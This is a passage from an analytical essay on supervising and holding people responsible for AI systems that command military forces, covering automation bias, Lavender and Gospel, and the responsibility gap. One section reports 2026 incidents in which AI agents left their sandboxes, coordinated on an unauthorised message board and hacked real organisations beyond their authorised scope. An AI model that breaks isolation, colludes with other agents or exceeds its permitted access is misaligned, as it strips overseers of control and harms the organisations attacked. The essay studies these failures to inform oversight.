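Truman could limit, question and replace MacArthur, so he did not have to rely entirely on the general's judgement about China. Such supervision is the fourth condition for trusting a general with soldiers' lives, and it helps only if superiors can step in before a bad decision takes effect. They control a general through orders that set limits, reports from the field, objections from his staff and, if necessary, dismissal. An army could supervise a machine in similar ways, though some would work better than others.

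### From orders to dismissal

A general can break the limits in his orders. In September 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told General MacArthur to use only South Korean ground troops along the Chinese and Soviet borders. A month later he lifted the restriction and sent American troops towards the Chinese border. When the Joint Chiefs questioned him, he cited military necessity, and they let the order stand.

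An army could write the same limit into an AI commander's instructions, and the AI might break it too. But the AI, unlike a general, could also be fitted with a separate, simpler program that checks every order and blocks any move by American units past a line on the map. This check works only for limits that someone has defined precisely, so it could not enforce an order to avoid provoking China.

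Checking orders one at a time also misses their total effect. Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and that armies have held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that finds 50 a day. Officers could correctly approve every one of those targets and still cause far more destruction than their government intended, so leaders would need to limit the total as well.

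A machine could be easier to supervise than a general because a general chooses what to report, whereas software can record every input, every plan it evaluated and every order. Investigators can also rerun a decision with one fact changed to see whether the order changes. But nobody can read a full record of thousands of orders during a battle, so someone, or more likely another program, has to select what leaders see.

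Leigh-Mallory could object to the paratroop landings because he had made his own estimate of the losses. American targeting still has room for such objections. Global Security Review describes a process in which analysts verify the intelligence and lawyers review the strike before a commander decides. An army with an AI commander could keep people in those jobs, or have a second program check the AI commander's decisions. These checks are weak if both programs learned from the same data, or if the analysts see only what the AI commander shows them.

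When Truman dismissed MacArthur, Matthew Ridgway, who already led the ground forces in Korea, took over at once. Switching off a program is easier than dismissing a popular general, but only if someone is ready to take its place. If 20 headquarters run the same program and their staffs have stopped planning, switching it off during a battle would leave all 20 without orders.

### What an approver needs

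Armed forces rely mostly on a person in the loop who approves what the software recommends. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that give commanders ranked courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, blame the lack of scrutiny on a mistaken presumption that such systems leave human judgement intact. Human judgement remains intact only if the approver has time, information that did not come from the software, the competence to recognise a bad plan, and the freedom to refuse it.

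Some checks take just as long with faster computers. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The head of Central Command said his forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to study the pattern of life, meaning who comes and goes and when. Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds of the ICRC, who cite the case in Wavell Room's *Algorithms of war*, note that people can observe such patterns only as fast as civilians create them. At the other extreme, Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, imagines a ship's gun that must hit 1,000 drones in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve. She has five milliseconds for each target, so in practice she can decide only whether to let the gun fire at all.

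Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve a system without trusting it. An officer might do so because a superior expects the system to be used, in which case she would not really be free to refuse.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, can cause an approver to err even when she has everything else she needs. People either follow wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff who expected Maven to flag outdated records before the Minab strike made the second mistake.

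More accurate software can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a planning program makes one serious error in 200 plans, and an officer reviews ten plans a day. She would see an error about once every 20 working days, after a long run of plans she was right to approve.

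### The Patriot crews and Petrov

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified both aircraft as enemy missiles. According to Wavell Room, one of the main failings investigators identified was that "operators were trained to trust the system's software". *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

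The crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They thought an anti-radar missile was coming at them, and the aircraft did not answer their electronic request to identify itself. The battery was missing some of its communications equipment, so the crew had little outside information. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. They had formal authority not to fire, but the army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, in effect teaching them automation bias.

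On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Protocol required Stanislav Petrov to report the alert to his superiors as an attack. Arab News recounts that he refused because he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Thirty years later, Petrov said that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it".

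Petrov had a few minutes to judge the report. Soviet ground radars showed nothing, and he knew enough about nuclear strategy to find the report strange. He dismissed it without permission. His reasoning worked because the false report was implausible. If Oko had reported 500 missiles, the same reasoning would have led him to believe it. A bad campaign plan would be harder to catch this way, because it is more likely to look sensible than absurd. It is also unclear whether Petrov prevented a launch, since his superiors would still have had to decide whether to order one.

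Petrov is famous because he was right to disbelieve his warning system. The crew of the *Vincennes* also went against what their system showed, but they were wrong. Cases like these show that people can catch a machine's errors and can also override it when it is correct, but not how often they do either.

### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and most could change their answer. Among those advised by an AI, the chance of switching was 19 per cent for people least familiar with the technology, 29 per cent for those with middling familiarity and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes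 people overconfident in it. But they counted switches towards both right and wrong answers, so the results show how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. The survey also dates from 2022, when few people had used a large language model.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those are percentages of all the easier trials, including ones where the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

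Military training may explain the gap, but the two groups took the test three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI. The cadets' practice score was also higher, at 77 per cent. The public scored 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two options. The adjustment covered practice scores, but it may not have captured how confident people felt in their answers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would be a serious problem for any army with good software. But the figure is probably inflated. The number of trials is about what we would expect if they counted every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the participant already agreed with the advice. A participant who was right from the start and kept her answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

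The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser, human or machine, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. This difference is sensible if the description is true. In a headquarters, the description would come from the supplier or the office that bought the system, so the approver's judgement would partly depend on the honesty of that source.

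The experiments closest to real targeting are in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real decision-support system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky says they found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns against relying too much on a single study.

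This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines. But a soldier can be warier of software than of a colleague and still approve too many bad strikes from both. It is also unclear whether extra detail helps people distinguish good targets from bad ones or merely reassures them, which would increase approvals of both. Participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, according to a reader's summary of the results on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

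For strategic decisions, the evidence concerns attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about imaginary AI systems whose features he varied. They trusted a system more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, left people some control and came under international oversight. An officer with these reasonable preferences might still approve a bad plan. None of these experiments tested whether senior officers could find a hidden flaw in a whole campaign plan, which supervising an AI commander would require.

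### Lavender and Gospel

Reports from Gaza describe much less caution than the Israeli experiment found. Israel has used two systems there, Lavender to identify suspected militants and Gospel to propose buildings and other sites to attack. An investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, summarised in CIGI's *AI at War*, found that Lavender marked about 37,000 Palestinians in the early weeks of the war. Officers often approved a name in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent. Arab News reports that analysts produced about 50 targets a year before they had systems of this kind, and as many as 100 a day with them.

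If the reported 10% error rate applied to the whole list of 37,000 names, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review the list in about 206 hours. At ten minutes per name, the review would take about 6,200 hours, or three weeks for 30 officers working ten-hour days. Ten minutes may not be enough to establish whether a man is a fighter, but the number of names alone does not seem to explain why reviews lasted only 20 seconds.

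The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement carried by Today in the Markets, it said the "system" was a database that analysts used to verify targets they had already identified, and that military procedures require an individual assessment of each target. JUSTICE, a legal journal, says that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The legal scholar Tal Mimran, quoted by AFCEA, calls Gospel a decision-support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. These statements describe the rules, and the investigation describes what officers did, so both could be accurate.

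Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. If they are right, the commanders exercised their most important control when they decided how sure the system had to be, before it produced any names. A careful officer reviewing the names could then correct individual mistakes but not a threshold that was too low. The military could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected.

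### Agents that exceeded their authority

Supervisors also need a machine to stay within its limits when nobody is watching, and several AI agents failed to do so in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A week after the attack ended, when Hugging Face had already made it public, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

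The agents at Hugging Face had been told to hack something, and none of the agents commanded troops or weapons, so these incidents don't show that Maven or any other military system has disobeyed its users. But armies use models from the same companies, as the Army War College did when it ran Donovan on GPT-4o. An army therefore can't assume that a capable model will respect a limit just because it is in the instructions. Technical barriers failed in these cases too, so a program that blocks forbidden orders would have to withstand a system that tries to get around it. OpenAI could delay a product, but an army that discovered the problem during a battle might have no other means of command.

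Disobedience can be desirable, since Petrov broke his instructions and most people are glad he did. His breach made the use of force less likely and left his superiors free to act, whereas MacArthur's committed his superiors to a risk they had tried to avoid. An army could reasonably let a machine decide on its own to decline or delay an attack but not to widen one, although even a delay can get soldiers killed.

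### When a veto costs lives

Simpson argues against relying on human approval. He starts with a 2016 match of the board game Go between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and the program estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Later commentators treated it as the move that won the game. Simpson expects military software to produce similar surprises, such as sending tanks into a town where doctrine calls for infantry. An officer who vetoes whatever looks wrong would reject the plans that give the machine its advantage.

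He concludes that commanders have a duty to follow a system if their army knows it will achieve the army's aims at less risk to soldiers and civilians, even if nobody can explain the system's plan. A patient may choose a worse treatment because she wants to understand it, since the risk is hers, but a commander who did the same would be risking other people's lives.

A simple rule shows when a veto is worth having. Let b be the share of the machine's plans that are bad, d the share of bad plans that the approver rejects, and f the share of good plans that she rejects by mistake. After a rejection, the army uses the staff's plan. This saves L lives if the machine's plan was bad and costs G lives if it was good. The veto saves lives overall when

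b × d × L > (1 − b) × f × G.

Suppose 5 per cent of plans are bad, the approver catches half of them, and each catch saves 200 lives. Her veto then saves an average of five lives per plan. If she also rejects 20 per cent of the good plans, and each of those mistakes leads to 40 deaths, the veto causes an average of 7.6 deaths per plan and does more harm than good. If she rejects only 10 per cent of the good plans, it causes 3.8 and is worth keeping. The danger is real, as Lushenko cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

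Simpson's duty applies only when the army knows that the machine is better. A later version of AlphaGo learned from 4.9 million games against itself under fixed rules. An army cannot get that much experience from real wars, and Simpson accepts that training cannot reproduce a real enemy. His argument is therefore strongest for frequent tactical decisions such as missile defence, where an army can build up a long record. For strategic decisions L may be enormous, since a bad plan could start a nuclear war. An approver is then worth having even if she wrongly rejects many good plans, provided that she would recognise the disastrous one.

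### Whether the skill to supervise survives

People may get worse at recognising bad plans once they stop making their own. Stewart and Hinds argue that staff come to understand a situation by working through it, and they quote Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". An officer who receives a finished plan for a river crossing has not spent two days finding out why the southern bridge is a trap. A related worry is that people would lose moral skill as well as this practical skill. Ringquist and Thompson apply this idea of "moral deskilling" to officers, and the Australian Army Research Centre traces it to the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

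People can fail when they have to take over from an automated system, as an Air France crash showed in June 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots stalled the aircraft without realising it, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. People would probably also have to take over from an AI commander at the worst moment, because that is when leaders would switch it off.

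Supervisors don't need to be able to do the whole job themselves. Roosevelt had never commanded an army, yet he supervised generals, with advice from officers such as George Marshall who had spent their careers planning operations. But some of a leader's advisers must still have the skill. Chess suggests that people can keep a skill after machines surpass them. Programs have beaten the best human players for about two decades, and people still play at a very high level because they train hard and compete without a computer's help. Armies would have to organize that practice deliberately, through exercises without AI like those Ringquist and Thompson propose.

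Armies could also measure whether the practice was working. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons among the real X-rays. In exercises, an army could similarly mix flawed plans with the machine's sound ones and count how many of each kind an officer rejected. These counts would give estimates of d and f, and yearly tests would show whether either was getting worse. Officers would have to know that nobody would punish them for rejecting a sound plan in good faith, or the test would measure their willingness to refuse as much as their skill.

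## Who answers for a machine's decision

The fifth condition for trusting a general is that someone must answer for the deaths when supervision fails. A general must explain his decisions afterwards, and he can lose his post or his freedom if they were reckless or criminal. A machine has no career or freedom to lose, so putting one in command may open a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the usual conditions for being blamed.

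### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, wrote what Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls the classic statement of the problem. It concerns autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagined an aircraft under an AI's control that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing malfunctions. The AI has full information and picks the attack for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asked whom to try instead, and his argument runs roughly like this:

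1. A war can be just only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, above all for civilian deaths.
2. The programmers don't deserve blame unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army about the machine's limits, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The officer who sends the machine out answers for it only while it resembles artillery, whose shells sometimes land off target. Once it really chooses its own targets, her orders no longer determine what it does, and blaming her becomes unfair.
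4. The machine can't take the blame, because blame makes sense only for something that people could punish, and punishment requires the capacity to suffer.
5. So nobody can fairly answer for these deaths, and using the machine is unethical.

Sparrow's main reason for the first step is respect. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. His practical reason is that courts can't enforce the laws of war if they have nobody to try. He allows for accidents, which happen in every war, but objects to methods of fighting that typically leave nobody responsible.

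Building a machine that could suffer would not solve the problem of who answers for its decisions. If its suffering mattered enough to count as punishment, its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would lose its reason for sending machines instead of people.

### What changes when the machine directs forces

Sparrow's aircraft acts alone, but an AI commander needs people to carry out its orders. Soldiers must refuse an order to shoot prisoners, and a court can try them if they obey, so someone could be blamed for carrying out some of the worst orders. But if the AI misidentifies a school as an ammunition depot and orders a pilot to bomb it, the pilot can't see the error and so can't be blamed in the same way.

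Responsibility is still hard to assign when a person makes the final decision. Sparrow described a fighter pilot whose display shows AI-processed radar data as icons marked friend or foe. Her decision to fire depends on the icons, and Sparrow doubted that she could answer for the result if they were wrong. An officer who approves a plan based on a machine's casualty estimate is in much the same position.

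An AI commander also has far more discretion than a weapon, which strengthens the third step of the argument. A gunner knows roughly how far a shell can stray, but a minister who sets only a broad aim may not foresee which targets an AI commander will choose.

Many of a general's worst decisions aren't crimes, so courts alone can't close this part of the responsibility gap. William Wright's attack on Stenay probably broke no law of war, but he still owed an explanation to the families of the soldiers he lost. Sparrow wrote mainly about enemies and civilians, but a soldier's parents have at least as strong a claim to know why their son died. He and Henschke later expected a human higher up the chain of command to be legally responsible.

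### Answering for a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) disputes the claim that the officer lacks control. On his definition, she controls an outcome if she can give an order that would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen if she didn't give the order. Suppose she sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. She doesn't control whether it bombs one particular truck, because in slightly different circumstances it would have picked another. But she does control whether the drone goes out, and so whether anyone in the region faces a risk from it.

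Himmelreich compares her to a killer who runs a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Because the killer also has bad intentions, Himmelreich adds a second example, in which a mountain rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader has to answer for the decision by justifying it and perhaps apologising, but deserves blame only if it was negligent or reckless.

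Suppose an AI commander picks a wrong target once in every 1,000 strikes, and the government expects it to order 5,000 strikes in a war. The expected number of mistakes is five, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, although nobody can predict which buildings will be hit by mistake. A minister who knew these figures couldn't claim to be surprised by a mistaken strike.

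The minister might not know the machine's error rate, however, and blame usually requires knowledge as well as control. Himmelreich's argument is about control. Michael Robillard, a philosopher who calls the responsibility gap a mistake, argues that if the machine is a moral agent, it bears responsibility itself. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people behind it, to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted otherwise. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident, no different from an unforeseeable fault in a rifle. By this standard, a minister who sent an untested machine to war would deserve blame for not finding out its error rate.

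Robillard also thinks it makes no moral difference whether a decision procedure runs in software or in an office full of workers. This seems wrong for military command, because a clerk can notice something odd, refuse to go on, and later tell an inquiry who ignored him.

A reader who commented on Robillard's post raised the more practical difficulty that, even if someone is always responsible in principle, so many programmers, trainers and officers may be involved that it is impossible to find out who. This is a serious problem for a court, and it calls for better records and clearer duties, but it doesn't show that nobody was at fault.

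### Agreeing to answer in advance

Armies already divide responsibility among ranks, and Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can also settle who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, even if nothing else connects her to it, in exchange for the prestige of the office.

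Before the Normandy landing, Eisenhower wrote a note accepting the blame if it failed. His case differs from that of someone who signs for a machine, because he had made the decision himself. The person who signs for a machine may have decided nothing, and volunteering for blame doesn't make a person guilty, just as a false confession to murder doesn't give the victim's family the murderer.

The proposal works better as an incentive. A general who will lose her career if the machine kills prisoners has good reason to demand tests, read the results and refuse to approve it if they are poor. If she approves it without reading test results, or despite poor ones, she is at fault in the ordinary way. This only works if she has the power to refuse and the army fills the post before the machine enters service, because after a disaster it could appoint whoever is easiest to blame.

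### Whether reliability matters more than blame

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that no one may be to blame for some deaths, and argue that this can be tolerable. But they deny that a nearly autonomous machine excuses the people who deploy it. Sparrow had compared such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to answer for what they do. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, and the adults who helped him arm its child soldiers are clearly responsible for the killings those children committed.

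For less autonomous machines, Simpson and Müller start with the example of a bridge. A regulator decides how reliable it must be, an engineer builds it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, perhaps nobody is. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. Someone may still owe compensation for harm outside that level, as the maker of a useful drug may owe something to the few patients it injures.

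In war, they set two conditions for using autonomous weapons. A force that includes these weapons must expose enemy civilians to a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. Because the comparison concerns civilians' total risk, a machine with a lower error rate can still fail the first condition by ordering many more strikes. They also reject Kasher and Yadlin's view that an army may shift risk from its own soldiers to the other side's civilians.

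Lowering the number of expected deaths isn't always enough to justify a decision. Simpson and Müller discuss an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, for 40 expected deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but does so by raising the risk for one million people to five times its original level. They find the second policy objectionable because it sacrifices the safety of some people for others. An AI commander that reduced civilian deaths overall by moving the fighting into one crowded valley would be open to the same objection.

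This is the best reply to Sparrow for decisions that armies make often. Most parents would rather their child survived than have an officer to blame for the death. But the reply depends on knowing r₂, and *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a system is reliable only for a particular task and a particular user. An AI commander that did well in desert tank battles might do badly in a siege. Strategic decisions are too rare for anyone to measure an error rate, so nobody could show that the machine met the tolerance level or use that level as an excuse.

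### Command responsibility

The law has a doctrine for leaders whose subordinates commit crimes. In 1945 an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita of failing to control troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines, and the United States hanged him the next year. The modern version is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. A military commander is liable under it if:

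- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to; and
- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it for prosecution.

The rule for civilian superiors is more lenient about knowledge. A minister can be held responsible only if he or she knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

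Article 28 does not fit a machine, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and the court can try only human beings. If software picks a school by mistake and the pilot believes it is a depot, no one below the minister has committed a crime that she failed to prevent. (An officer who deliberately used a machine to kill civilians would be guilty of the killings herself, and prosecutors wouldn't need Article 28.)

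An AI commander that gives orders to human soldiers creates a further difficulty. If those soldiers murdered prisoners, a human general who ignored reports of the murders would be liable. If an AI commander failed to act on the reports, prosecutors would have to show that a human above it had effective control of the troops and should have known about the murders. A state that replaced its generals with software could therefore remove the people the doctrine of command responsibility was designed to hold liable, unless it assigned the generals' legal duties to named officers.

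Oimann and Salatino (2025), of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, consider whether courts could apply command responsibility by analogy, treating the machine as the subordinate. They think the theory is sound but advise caution, partly because of psychological evidence. In one study they cite, people in Japan, Germany and the United States judged a version of Sparrow's case. Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible whether he had sent a human pilot or an autonomous aircraft, while Germans and Americans held him more responsible when he had sent the machine. But participants still blamed him less than they blamed a human pilot who did the same thing as the machine, and many were willing to blame the machine itself. If voters feel the same way, a government might find it easy to blame the software.

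Human hierarchies have a similar weakness. Oimann and Salatino also describe experiments in which people estimated the time between an action and its effect, which tends to seem shorter when people feel they caused the effect. By this measure, both those who gave orders and those who carried them out felt less that they had caused the effect. We hold human commanders responsible anyway, and the law could do the same for people who command through machines.

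### Appointing a general and installing an algorithm

Courts have rarely punished people for the crimes of a general they appointed. The exceptions tend to be leaders who knew that crimes were going on. After the Second World War, the Tokyo tribunal convicted Japan's former foreign minister, Koki Hirota, partly because he had not pressed the cabinet to stop the army's atrocities in Nanjing. A minister who picks a respected officer and learns of a massacre only afterwards can usually blame the officer, who made the choice and can be punished for it in court.

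The people who install an algorithm should answer for more of its decisions than the people who appoint a general answer for his. They can't blame a general for what the machine does, and they can test it more thoroughly before they choose it. A government can run software through the same simulated battle 1,000 times, change one fact and see what it does, which is impossible with a candidate for general.

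Over time, it gets harder to establish who is responsible for a machine's decision. One minister might buy the system, her successor might extend its powers, and the supplier might update it every month. By the time it gives a disastrous order, the people who made the main decisions about it may have left. The army could require a named person to approve each version of the system for each task, with the test results attached.

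### One hundred deaths from an old record

Suppose an AI commander is directing the corps after the river crossing. It orders an air strike on a warehouse that the army's database lists as an ammunition depot. The record is three years old, and families who fled the fighting now live in the building. The order looks lawful, since a depot is a military target and the software predicts two civilian deaths. An officer approves the strike after a minute, and the bombs kill 100 civilians.

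**The approving officer** probably committed no war crime. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors would have to show that she meant to attack civilians or knew that the harm would be clearly excessive, and she thought she was hitting a depot. Her country could punish her under military law for neglecting her duty if she skipped a required check. Whether she deserves moral blame depends on what she could have done. If the screen showed the record's age and she had time to ask for a new photograph, she deserves blame. If she had one minute and the screen showed no date, she could hardly have caught the error, even without automation bias.

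**The minister** put the machine in command and may have set the one-minute limit. If tests showed that the machine relied on old records, or if she never asked for tests, she shares the blame for the deaths. Article 28 would not apply to her, since no subordinate committed a crime. But she could lose her office, which requires no proof of guilt. Lord Carrington resigned as Britain's foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, although many others had also failed to prevent the invasion.

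**The developer** deserves blame if it could have foreseen the fault. A program that compares each record's date with a limit is easy to write, so leaving it out fails Simpson and Müller's second condition even if the system makes fewer mistakes than a human staff. The company may reply, as Palantir did after Minab, that the army supplied the data. The army may reply that it expected the software to flag old records, and both could be at fault. Suing the company would be difficult in the United States. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of some of the victims sued the American government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat.

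A human general who relied on the same record would probably escape conviction too. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of a mapping error, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and nobody went to prison. The lack of a guilty person after an honest mistake therefore predates machine decisions. But an inquiry could ask the general why he picked that building and what doubts he had, and his government could remove him if he answered poorly.

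The difference is much greater if the machine had accurate data and ordered the families killed because its scoring rule rewarded frightening the enemy. A general who did that would be a war criminal. With a machine, the nearest human equivalent is whoever wrote or approved the rule, who may not have foreseen that it would lead to such an order.

### Whether the state can answer

Sparrow looked for an individual to put on trial, but a state can also be responsible. Toni Erskine, in *AI and the future of IR*, distinguishes three possible kinds of moral agent: individual humans, institutions and machines. Some formal organisations are institutional moral agents because they can deliberate, reflect on their actions and the likely effects, and act on their conclusions. Machines with the same capacities would be synthetic moral agents. Today's machines lack those capacities, so treating one as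 if it could bear the blame is a mistake, which Erskine calls misplaced responsibility.

This leaves the state as a serious candidate for responsibility in the warehouse strike. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations of the treaty where the case demands it. The officer and the pilots belong to the armed forces, so the state can't attribute the strike to the software. A lawyer would still have to show a violation, such as a failure to take feasible precautions. Not checking a three-year-old record looks like such a failure.

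Unlike an officer, a state can pay the families, open its files and withdraw the system from every headquarters at once. It also outlasts ministers and suppliers, which helps when responsibility is spread over many years. But it is largely free to decide whether to do any of this, because foreign victims can seldom take it to court. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner, without admitting legal liability.

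No one can imprison a state. Its taxpayers, including those who opposed the war, bear the cost of compensation, and officials may prefer to let the treasury pay while they keep their jobs. Sparrow's demand that someone accept responsibility seems only partly met if a government apologises but can't name anyone who made the decision or explain why the machine chose its target. State liability works best alongside individual duties, because a government that has to pay for errors has a reason to find out who caused them.

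Lukas Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* holds developers responsible for foreseeable flaws, operators for how they use the system, commanders for authorising it and states for the rules that govern it. Filler argues that any gap in responsibility comes from institutions' choices or negligence, not from the technology. He is more worried about what he calls a "moral car wash", in which layers of calculation let leaders feel that the system authorised the killing instead of them. Detailed logs show how the machine reached its answer, but they don't prevent this, because someone still has to accept responsibility for acting on that answer.

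### The wrong of refusing a safer machine

Filler thinks that a minister who keeps the machine out of command to avoid these difficulties could still have dirty hands, a term philosophers use for the guilt that remains when a leader does harm to prevent something worse. If an AI system would kill fewer civilians and she chooses a less discriminating human process because it is easier to defend, she accepts avoidable deaths to protect her own conscience. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that if machines could reliably keep to the laws of war, armies would have strong moral reasons to use them, partly because fewer young soldiers would carry the guilt of wrongful killings.

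A weak point in Filler's version is that he describes the safer option as more precise but "less proven". If nobody has proved that the machine saves lives, a minister who turns it down isn't knowingly accepting avoidable deaths. Filler also writes that a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. His argument, like the case against letting officers veto a machine's plans, is strong only where an army has good evidence.

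Where the evidence is good, the minister should have to justify refusing the machine as carefully as using it. In practice she is unlikely to face the same pressure to justify a refusal. The families from the warehouse know whom they lost and can demand an explanation. Nobody can identify the civilians a better system would have spared, so their families won't know to ask for one.

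## Who may hand a decision over

A minister with good evidence in a machine's favor may still have no right to put it in command. The last of the six conditions for trusting a general is that whoever gave the general command had lawful authority to do so. In the United States, the president nominates generals and the Senate confirms them. The military buys software, however, and officers can later give it a larger role without asking the Senate.

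### Starting a war

In *Delegating War Initiation to Machines* (2024), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that a state could hand a machine the decision to go to war without describing it that way. Attacks by hypersonic missiles or through computer networks may come so fast that a state sets a system to respond, or even strike first, without human approval. Once the system uses force, the state may be at war, so switching it on may amount to delegating that decision. Deeks gives two examples in an interview in Practice Source's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. A nuclear command system could determine on its own when to launch against an attack that seemed imminent. A cyber-defence system could respond to an attack on military bases by activating code planted earlier in the attacker's networks, causing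 physical damage.

A leader can make the decision in advance and leave the machine only to carry it out, but only if the instruction is narrow. A president who orders a ship's guns to fire at any missile within five miles has decided what will happen and when. But an instruction to respond to an "imminent attack" still requires a judgment about whether an attack is imminent, and once the system is running, only the machine makes that judgment.

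Even a narrow instruction carries a risk of error for as long as the system is on. If an automatic system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of wrongly classifying something harmless as an attack, the chance of at least one false response over ten years is 1 − 0.99999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 3.6 per cent. The leader who switches it on accepts that risk on behalf of successors who may never have seen the figure.

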